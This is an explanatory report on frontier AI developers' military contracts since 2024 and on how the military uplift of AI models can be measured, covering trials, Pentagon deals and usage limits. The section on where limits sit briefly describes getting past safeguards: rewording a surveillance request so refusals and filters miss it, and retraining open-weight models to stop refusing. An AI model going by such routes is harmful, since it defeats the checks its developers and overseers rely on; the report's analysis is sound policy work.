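# Defence contracts of frontier AI developers and the assessment of military uplift

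## What does it mean to assess the military uplift of an AI model?

Military uplift is the gain in an actor's military capability from having a particular AI model, compared with the best tools that actor would have without it. The actor might be an army, a government laboratory or an armed group. The gain might be faster planning, the same intelligence work with fewer analysts, or a skill the actor lacked. An uplift assessment is a test or judgement of how large that gain is, for whom, and at what task.

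The idea of military uplift grew out of a narrower worry that an AI model might help an amateur to build a weapon of mass destruction or break into a computer network. Frontier developers (the companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability) test their models for this. Since 2024 several of them have also sold models to armed forces, which buy them in the hope of uplift, whereas safety testers hope to find almost none.

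People also use "uplift" loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, whereas the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks. Anthropic's usage is close to the UK institute's but lacks a method. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which leaves out the human user.

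### The baseline

For an actor *a* and a task *t*, the definition comes to this:

uplift(*a*, *t*) = performance(*a*, *t*, with the model) − performance(*a*, *t*, with the best alternative)

Testers can measure performance by the share of attempts that succeed, the hours of work per finished product, or anything else they can count. When less is better, as with hours, the subtraction is reversed. Many studies report a ratio instead of a difference, and this choice affects how large the uplift appears. For example, a rise in success from 1% to 4% is a fourfold uplift, or three more successes per hundred attempts.

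Most of the difficulty in assessing uplift lies in the baseline, meaning what a force could do without the model. Stanley (2026), testifying to the House Armed Services Committee in May 2026 on behalf of the Pentagon's AI office, credited two of the office's software systems with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds" in a current operation. The comparison was with Iraq and Afghanistan, where analysts went through drone footage by hand. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance similarly claims that, in exercises with one of those systems, 20 soldiers approached the efficiency of a 2,000-strong targeting cell from the Iraq war. These claims come from a buyer and an enthusiast, and neither rests on a controlled test. Even if both are accurate, they are not estimates of uplift, because a US staff that lost its newest software would use last year's software rather than return to the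 methods of 2003.

A baseline can also be too new. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave every participant an AI model and varied which one. People working with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with the older one, Opus 4.6, reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That figure is useful to somebody deciding whether to upgrade, but it does not measure what either model adds over having none. The developer Reflection made a similar comparison in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), testing whether its Beam model helped novices plan a biological attack more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. It concluded that neither model offered material help. The sample was small, with one marked outlier, and comparing two models can only rank them. Testing whether either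 one helps at all requires a third group with no model.

The newer baseline also faces a policy objection, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a slippery slope. If developers measure each release only against the models already available, every step looks small while the total keeps growing. After ten releases, each 1.2 times as useful as the last, the tenth would be about 6.2 times as useful as the starting point, though no single comparison would have seemed alarming. An assessor therefore needs to measure both the gain over the best available alternative, to help decide whether to sell or withhold the model, and the gain over a fixed baseline, such as the same staff with no language model, to help judge how far AI has changed what an army can do.

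### A trial with 153 novices

The best public example of a measured uplift is a laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants were set five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with every chatbot the organisers knew of blocked. The people who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

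Success meant completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so uplift by the formula above was minus 1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

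Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that each task informed the estimates for the others and differences in individual skill did not obscure the result. They estimate that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to give it less weight. But it is consistent with their observation that the group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

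The trial did correct expectations. Subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted, on average, 27% success with AI and 12% without. These predictions, based on judgement alone, were far from the trial's results.

A trial like this measures at once what the model can do at its best and how much of that the participants manage to get out of it, as a member of the team pointed out in a post for METR (2026). Testers use the word elicitation for drawing out a model's full capability. It can fail in ordinary ways. For example, two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to look at. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), a separate study of biology problems on a screen, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. It also found that the models working alone often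 beat the novices using them, which means those novices were not getting the models' full capability.

Wrong advice from the models caused some of the failures in the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the trial's transcripts and notebooks. On one task, only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who had asked for materials then used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were rerun, though reviewing old transcripts cannot replace a rerun.

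### The same model in different hands

An army differs from 77 undergraduates in nearly every way that affects the result. It has trained people, money, engineers who can build tools around a model, and years to learn how to use it. The following case, including its figures, is invented only to show how the answer depends on the user.

The task is to plan an overnight move of a brigade's supplies. The measure is staff hours per usable plan, calculated by dividing the hours each attempt takes by the share of attempts that an experienced umpire would accept. If a group spends 100 hours on each attempt and one in twenty is acceptable, it spends 2,000 hours per usable plan.

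| User (invented figures) | Hours per usable plan, without the model | With the model | Ratio | Plans a year | Hours saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group with no trained planners, using the web | 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 | 40 ÷ 0.20 = 200 | 10 | 1 | 1,800 |
| Trained army staff with ordinary planning software | 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 | 24 ÷ 0.80 = 30 | 2.7 | 100 | 5,000 |
| State laboratory with its own planning system, serving a whole army | 10 ÷ 0.80 = 12.5 | 9 ÷ 0.90 = 10 | 1.25 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

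The armed group's uplift is eight times the state laboratory's when measured as a ratio, but the laboratory saves more hours in a year. Uplift also depends on the baseline. If the trained staff in the middle row could buy a rival's model that produces a usable plan in 33 hours, the uplift from this one would fall from 2.7 times to 1.1 times.

Evidence from other fields supports part of this pattern. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, randomly assigned access to AI among 673 German IT apprentices and found that gains tended to be larger on tasks where performance without AI was lowest. For biological risk, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect states to receive less relative uplift because they start from a high level, though even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms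 when backed by specialists, private data and advanced equipment. They add that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices, which the table does not show, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Saving time on planning also does little for a group that lacks the lorries to carry out the plan.

"Novice", "staff" and "state" are rough labels. Zhang (2026) proposes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that testers specify a user in advance by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a description, an uplift figure is hard to interpret because the reader cannot tell which row of the table it belongs to.

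The US Air Force has run experiments close to the invented case. The service's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, 48% of which were viable, while AI systems took under a minute and the best of them reached 97%. In an earlier round, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2025). Speed is easy to measure, but the hours needed per usable plan also depend on how many of the plans work.

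The later result is impressive, but it is not an uplift estimate. The published figures compare machines with people, whereas a commander wants to know how people with the tool compare with the same people without it. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario, so the human score may be a weak baseline.

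### Whose gain, and whose decision

Three kinds of beneficiary matter. The first is the developer's own state, which for most of these companies is the United States and which gains openly and deliberately through contracts. A foreign state may gain by buying access, stealing the model or downloading one that its developer has published. Khlaaf and Myers West (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that commercial models trained on personal data could feed an adversary's surveillance and targeting, and complain that attention to hypothetical weapons has crowded out attention to these present uses. A non-state group usually starts with the least and, as in the table, may show the largest ratio. The same ratio of 2.7 can be a selling point, a strategic loss or an emergency, depending on who gains it. The figures for the two kinds of state also interact, since an advantage that both armies acquire may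 leave neither better off against the other.

Measuring uplift is a separate task from judging whether it is acceptable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. No trial can determine whether that doubling is tolerable, and developers' own rules often leave the question open. One threshold reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) refers to "material uplift" beyond publicly available tools, without a figure for how much is material. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does report the results of its trial, which had 527 teams of testers, against a threshold (below it overall, slightly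 above it for radiological weapons), but someone had to decide where to set that threshold.

The third job is to act, by withholding a model, restricting who may use it, changing a contract or refusing a purchase. This takes authority over the seller or the buyer, which an organisation doesn't gain by having a good laboratory. The data company Scale AI built a chemistry test with the US government's centre for testing AI models, but its head of policy told reporters that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

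Secrecy complicates even the first job in a military assessment. The umpire who decides whether a supply plan is usable has to know the army's doctrine (its settled methods for fighting and moving), the capacity of its current software, and what the enemy could do to the convoy. Much of that is often classified, and publishing the result would show an adversary where the army had become faster and where it had not. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) contrasts civilian models, which people often test in the open, with military applications, which states typically test covertly. Testers can use an unclassified site, as the Air Force did in Las Vegas for its earlier planning experiment (Henley, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, 2025), but this presumably limits how much real intelligence a scenario can contain. Wartime conditions are also hard to test for, since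 a military test has to capture a model's reliability in situations nobody has met before, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) stresses. Some civilian researchers deliberately avoid military assessment. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) excludes military settings from its scope while acknowledging their importance.

The knowledge needed for an assessment is therefore split between the developer and the armed forces. The developer has the model, can make a reduced-safeguard version (one with refusals and filters weakened, so that testers see its full capability), and employs the people best at eliciting that capability. The armed forces have the baseline, the doctrine and the intelligence about adversaries. When the government buys the model from the developer for those same forces, both have a stake in the result, whether or not it influences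 them. This raises the questions of who can credibly measure the uplift, who should judge whether it is acceptable, and who would act if it were not.

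## What have AI developers sold to militaries since 2024?

Since 2024, frontier developers have supplied armed forces mainly by selling directly to defence ministries, letting defence contractors and cloud companies put their models into their own products, and building special versions of their models for government customers. Most of the known business is with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

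The table lists the main publicly known deals. A ceiling is the most the buyer can spend under an agreement, and obligated money is what the buyer has legally committed to spend. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Pentagon's label for networks that handle secret data, and IL7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified networks.

| Date | Seller | Customer or partner | What it supplied | Money made public | Network |
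|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Pentagon | Work on open-source cybersecurity tools | None | Not public |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, with Palantir and Amazon Web Services | US intelligence and defence agencies | Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software | None | IL6 |
| By November 2024 | Meta | US defence partners | Access to Llama models | None | Not public |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | Anduril | Joint development of AI against drones | None | Not public |
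| June 2025 | Anthropic | US national-security agencies | Claude Gov, adapted models | None | Classified |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Pentagon | Prototypes | $200 million ceiling, about $2 million obligated | Not public |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | Pentagon | Prototypes | The same for each company | Not public |
| December 2025 | Several suppliers possible | Pentagon staff | GenAI.mil, a general AI platform | None | Unclassified |
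| February 2026 | xAI and OpenAI, separately | Pentagon | Their models | None | Classified |
| May 2026 | SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Pentagon | Models and infrastructure | None | IL6 and IL7 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | NATO | Cybersecurity models | None | Not public |

### Direct contracts

Some of the earliest direct work was on cybersecurity. In January 2024 OpenAI was building open-source security software with the Pentagon, according to Babel's *OpenAI співпрацює з Пентагоном у сфері кібербезпеки*, a Ukrainian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a challenge to create software that automatically repairs security flaws.

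The most widely reported awards came in the summer of 2025. OpenAI won its contract in June. On 14 July CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. Kelly (2025) confirmed Google's award in a company post, and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) covered xAI's announcement. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a series of tasks with limited human direction. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) compared these to virtual personal assistants for mundane jobs.

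OpenAI and the Pentagon described the award somewhat differently. OpenAI (2025) gave examples such as better health care for service members and their families, easier handling of purchasing data, and cyber defence, while the Pentagon's notice covers both warfighting and business functions. Both descriptions can be accurate because the agreement is broad, but someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would expect mostly office work.

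Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon suggests how closely a direct supplier can work with its customer. Anthropic said it would help the Pentagon find where AI could have the most effect, build prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on the Pentagon's data, and exchange performance data and operational feedback. Under the agreement, Anthropic and the Pentagon would share much of the information needed to assess uplift.

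Until the end of February 2026, the Pentagon and other national-security agencies used Claude, Anthropic's model, for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The relationship then broke down because Anthropic would not drop two limits on military use.

### The classified-network agreements

The Pentagon was signing up Anthropic's competitors for classified work before its break with Anthropic. In a July letter to the defence secretary, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites an Axios report of 23 February that xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok models in classified systems. On 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement as well (Gates, 2026, *Legal Report*). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI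 Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) describes it as a deal to deploy OpenAI's models within the Pentagon's classified network.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Early press reports listed seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the first release (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

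Not all eight agreements supply a new frontier model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the group included suppliers of open-source models, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Warren asked the Pentagon what criteria it had used to select Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed start-up that she said had not yet released a model to the public.

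A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies already had contracts on the day of the announcement and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available on the classified networks, or how much it would pay the companies, if anything. The announcement therefore shows that eight companies were willing to supply classified networks and that the Pentagon was willing to accept them, but not that any soldier or analyst was using a particular model there by May.

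Michael presented having several suppliers as an advantage in itself, saying the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With several suppliers, the Pentagon can replace one that refuses a use, so any single company's refusal has less effect on what the military can do. In an assessment of one model's uplift, the best alternative for comparison may soon be another developer's model on the same network.

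### Supply through a contractor or a cloud company

Many military users use frontier models through another company's software. In November 2024 Anthropic joined the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. The companies' announcement, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), describes Claude as part of Palantir's AI platform, for work such as processing large amounts of complex data. Palantir's system held IL6 accreditation and ran on Amazon's servers, and Amazon was a key investor in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

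By 2026 Claude was in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense. CDAO's July 2025 announcement also described indirect channels for general use. Staff at the combatant commands, which run US operations in each region, could use commercial models through an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage. Other staff could use models built into the Pentagon's existing data platforms, including Maven.

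In late 2024, OpenAI and the defence-technology company Anduril agreed to jointly develop AI for use against drones and other uncrewed systems, according to the Czech news site natoaktual.cz, which cites The Guardian. Of the deals in the table, this one has the clearest connection to combat, but the announcement of a plan is not evidence that any army received a working system.

Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* mentions that Meta had recently made its Llama models available to defence partners. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that users can download the learned numbers that make it up and run their own copy. A contractor can therefore use Llama without buying anything from Meta, so the use may not appear in procurement records.

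Indirect supply also divides knowledge of what a model is doing among several organisations. Palantir can see how Claude fits into an analyst's work, and the agency knows what the analyst is trying to achieve. Anthropic knows the model best but is further from the task. If a commander finds that planning has become faster, none of them can easily work out alone how much of the gain came from the model and how much from Palantir's software, the data and the staff.

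### Versions built for government

A government model variant is a model that a developer has adapted for government work. The clearest public example is Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced it in June, when agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it. According to Anthropic, the adapted models refuse less often when they handle classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better.

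Each of these changes should make the model more useful to an intelligence analyst than the version on public sale, so results from the public version may understate what the government's version can do. Anthropic said that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, which is somewhat reassuring, but only people who work in classified environments can use these models, so outside researchers cannot repeat the tests. Claude Gov also differs from the reduced-safeguard models that testers use. It is a product for customers, and Anthropic has described fewer refusals for classified material but has not suggested that it removed safeguards in general.

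AI products sold "for government" do not always use a different model. OpenAI for Government offers custom models for national security "on a limited basis", but it also offers the company's ordinary models in secure environments, including through ChatGPT Gov. Google's Gemini for Government, which the US government's central purchasing agency announced in August 2025, is a discounted package of AI and cloud services for the whole federal government, including the military. GSA (2025) outlines the terms.

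Some of the customers closest to weapons work are outside the armed forces. In July 2025 Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would give more than 10,000 scientists, researchers and staff access to advanced AI, and that wider access to Claude would support research on subjects including nuclear deterrence. OpenAI was deploying models at Livermore and two other national laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. All three belong to the Energy Department and design or maintain US nuclear weapons, so a count of Pentagon contracts would miss them.

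### What "up to $200 million" means

The Pentagon announced each of the 2025 prototype awards as worth $200 million, and most news reports repeated the figure. That amount is a ceiling, which the Pentagon is not committed to spending. HigherGov, a commercial database that copies federal award records, lists $1,999,998, or 1% of the ceiling, as the sum obligated at signing to each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It lists a fourth agreement on the same terms under the name AIQ Phase LLC. This is presumably xAI's, since CDAO named only four companies and the four agreement numbers run in sequence. Together the ceilings come to $800 million, of which the Pentagon committed about $8 million at signing.

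When OpenAI's award was new, Breaking Defense contrasted its one-year schedule with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which often spread a headline sum over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. The award's record, last updated on 31 March 2026, suggests it is more like those contracts. By then the Pentagon had moved the agreement's end date from June 2026 to June 2027, and the potential value in the record had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

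Contracts in this market commonly have ceilings far above the money committed. Google's contract to supply the Pentagon with cloud services has a ceiling of $9 billion, but the Pentagon obligated nothing when it signed, because it commits money as individual offices place orders (AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract* reproduces the notice). Under such an agreement, a company earns revenue only as it does the work ordered. An announcement of "up to $200 million" is therefore weak evidence of income, and using it to measure a developer's dependence on the military will probably overstate that dependence.

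The $2 million probably understates the business, however, partly because of the legal form of the 2025 awards. They are other transaction agreements, which let the Pentagon write its own terms instead of following the standard federal purchasing rules. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that after a successful prototype the Pentagon may award the production work to the same company without a new competition, provided that it awarded the prototype agreement competitively. A small prototype agreement can thus lead to a much larger contract. The money is hard to trace from one to the other because, GAO found, the Pentagon does not systematically track standard production contracts that grow out of these prototypes.

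Money also reaches developers through intermediaries. Ask Sage won an Army contract for generative AI in February 2025, also with a ceiling of $200 million. HigherGov lists about $19.5 million of it as obligated, nearly ten times what it lists for OpenAI's own prototype. Some of the money presumably pays for models from frontier developers, but the record doesn't break it down by model. Bills from Palantir and the cloud companies may likewise include a developer's model without listing its price.

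### Counting use at the Pentagon and NATO

Most of the results that customers have published are usage figures. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's secure but unclassified AI platform, opened in December 2025. By May 2026, according to the War Department, more than 1.3 million people had used it, sending tens of millions of prompts and setting up hundreds of thousands of agents. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 100 million, the average user had sent 15 to 77 prompts in five months, or three to 15 a month. A minority may use the platform heavily, but the average suggests that many of the 1.3 million had tried it without reorganising their work around it.

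The War Department also claimed that people were "cutting many tasks from months to days". It did not identify the tasks or explain how it had timed them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the comparison is with last year's software or with paper forms. Warren objected that the Pentagon had offered only the quantity of use as evidence of success. Her objection seems right insofar as a head count shows that staff have access and some curiosity, but not whether their work improved.

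The largest known arrangement outside the United States is OpenAI's supply of models to NATO, which OpenAI announced on 17 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. NATO's communications and information agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to models from Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, to review software, investigate suspicious activity, and find and fix flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month. This figure is a maximum and includes everything the models read, so a tool that repeatedly scans large bodies of code would use a very large number of tokens whether or not it found anything.

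OpenAI did not publish a price, and NATO is still working out what the tools cost to run. Dylan Browne, who heads the agency, said that as NATO expands its use it will learn more about token consumption and the economics of AI models, which will help it "evaluate competing solutions", according to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. This suggests that NATO has probably not yet measured precisely what OpenAI's tools add.

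OpenAI offered some evidence of results from civilian agencies. When the EU's cybersecurity bodies reviewed 27 software projects, the software's maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. This high rate suggests that the tools do not overwhelm defenders with false alarms. However, the review used several companies' models, and the rate does not measure uplift, because it does not show how many of the same flaws the reviewers would have found with their existing tools. Ukraine's digital ministry also uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure, so wartime use of these models already extends beyond the armed forces.

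### What the public record leaves out

The most obvious gap in the public record is the contract texts. Senator Warren wrote in July 2026 that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms of the classified-network agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms and whether they were the same for all eight companies. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February and May, and how xAI's February terms differed from the later ones. The companies' own summaries cannot answer these questions because they leave out definitions and exceptions.

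The databases show what the Pentagon committed under particular unclassified agreements on particular dates. The sums for the classified-network agreements are not public. Even a complete list of payments would not show each model's value, because a developer may charge little at first to win a customer or be paid through a cloud company.

Little is known about who uses the models for what, and the tasks are the least documented part. Goodwin's list for Claude includes "operational planning", which could cover the supply move in the earlier example or the choice of what to strike. Warren asked the Pentagon whether it uses AI at any stage of selecting targets, which tools it uses, how it checks their accuracy, and how it tests one company's model against another's for a given job. Outsiders cannot calculate uplift without a named task and a comparison. The public record shows at most who could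 supply whom, on which kind of network, and sometimes the maximum that could be paid.

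## Which military uses do developers still forbid?

Few frontier developers now forbid all military use. In the Pentagon agreements whose wording is partly public, the remaining limits concern mass surveillance of Americans, weapons that operate without human control and, in OpenAI's case, certain high-stakes automated decisions. Most of these limits are qualified in ways that tie them to what the law or Pentagon policy already requires. Military customers can use the models for planning, logistics and intelligence analysis, and apparently for help with choosing targets if a person stays in charge.

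### How the published rules changed

OpenAI used to have the plainest ban on military use. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy (the published rules on what customers may do with its models) prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The rewritten policy prohibited customers from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. An OpenAI spokesperson explained that the company wanted to pursue national-security uses that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA.

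The hypothetical staff officer who plans a brigade's overnight supply move would have broken the old rule, but could reasonably argue that the new one allows it, since a convoy timetable is not a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the change left room for this sort of operational support, and thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, objected that the new text emphasised legal compliance over safety, and much military activity is lawful.

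OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, still bans the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. It also bans national-security, law-enforcement or intelligence use "without our review and approval". A copy of the policies printed in October 2025 already had the approval rule for national security and intelligence, so the newer version extends it to law enforcement.

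OpenAI may grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions", though it requires every customer to preserve human judgement over the use of force and forbids mass domestic surveillance. It does not list the restrictions that an exception can lift, so readers cannot tell whether the weapons ban applies to a defence ministry or only to the general public.

In 2018 Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment and search and rescue. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence,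 and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), but no longer names applications it will refuse to develop.

In 2024 Anthropic and Meta kept their general restrictions but made exceptions, Anthropic for selected government agencies and Meta for defence users in the United States and allied countries. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) recounts that by February 2026 Anthropic was defending two limits in its Pentagon contract, on domestic mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026), xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms for classified work similar to the "any lawful purpose" wording that Google agreed to. Any restrictions xAI places on ordinary customers probably have little bearing on its Pentagon business.

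### Where a limit can sit

A developer can limit military use through its published policy or a particular customer's contract. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, or run filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and can block them. The method affects who can change the limit and whether the developer would learn of a breach. Breaches are especially hard to detect on a classified network, where most of the developer's staff cannot see what users type.

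| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | Can the developer see a breach on a classified network? |
|---|---|---|
| Public usage policy | The developer alone, at any time | Not through the policy itself, which contains no means of monitoring |
| Contract | The developer and the buyer together | Only if the contract gives the developer access to records of use |
| Trained refusals | The developer, or anybody able to train the model further | No. A refusal may stop the request, but the developer hears nothing of it |
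| Filters run by the developer | The developer, unless the contract gives the buyer a say | Possibly, if cleared employees may read what the filters flag |

In another invented case, an analyst on a classified network uploads phone-location records bought from a data broker and asks which phones were present at a protest in Chicago and where they spent the following night. The usage policy and the contract may both forbid this, but neither has any effect until somebody notices. A model trained to refuse such work might refuse, but if the analyst leaves out the city and the word "protest", the request looks like sorting a table of numbers. A filter applied to the same text has the same weakness, but it can keep a record, so a cleared employee could later ask why one user had run forty such searches.

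Developers adjust refusals for government customers. Claude Gov refuses less often on classified material, but this change is inside the model and would not be visible in a public policy. Anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model such as Llama can retrain it not to refuse and run it without filters. The licence is then the only remaining limit, and the developer cannot see how the model is used.

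### What "lawful" leaves open

On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon set out to remove developers' own limits on military use. In a memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its staff to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. This language lets the department use a model for any purpose the law allows, though the developer can still set its own rules for other customers.

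The Pentagon has a reasonable case for demanding "all lawful use" in its contracts. Elected governments and courts decide what armed forces may do, and a commander would not want a supplier to settle the matter by its own judgement during an operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the point more harshly, accusing Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over operational decisions. But the commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls the demand highly unusual contract language. Defense One (2026) reads the memorandum as meaning that AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

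Much therefore depends on the law, which places few restrictions on autonomous weapons. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapon systems. When the Pentagon revised it in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The directive does set requirements, including that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander who approves each strike plainly meets that requirement, but whether approving a list of 200 targets in ten minutes also meets it depends on what "appropriate" means.

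A directive is also easier to change than a statute. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026), and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels" requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would stop a defence secretary from deleting the phrase but leave it as open to interpretation as before.

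Analysts also disagree about what the directive should count as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, and that the definition has to change to include it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update. The dispute matters for language models because they are much more likely to be used to select targets than to steer drones.

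Surveillance law has a different gap. Much of the information needed to profile an American is public or for sale in scattered pieces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a statement quoted by TechYes that powerful AI can assemble these harmless pieces into a comprehensive picture of anybody "automatically and at massive scale". If each purchase is lawful, a contract that permits all lawful uses may also permit assembling the picture. Lawmakers wrote the older rules when the labour of combining the pieces helped protect people's privacy.

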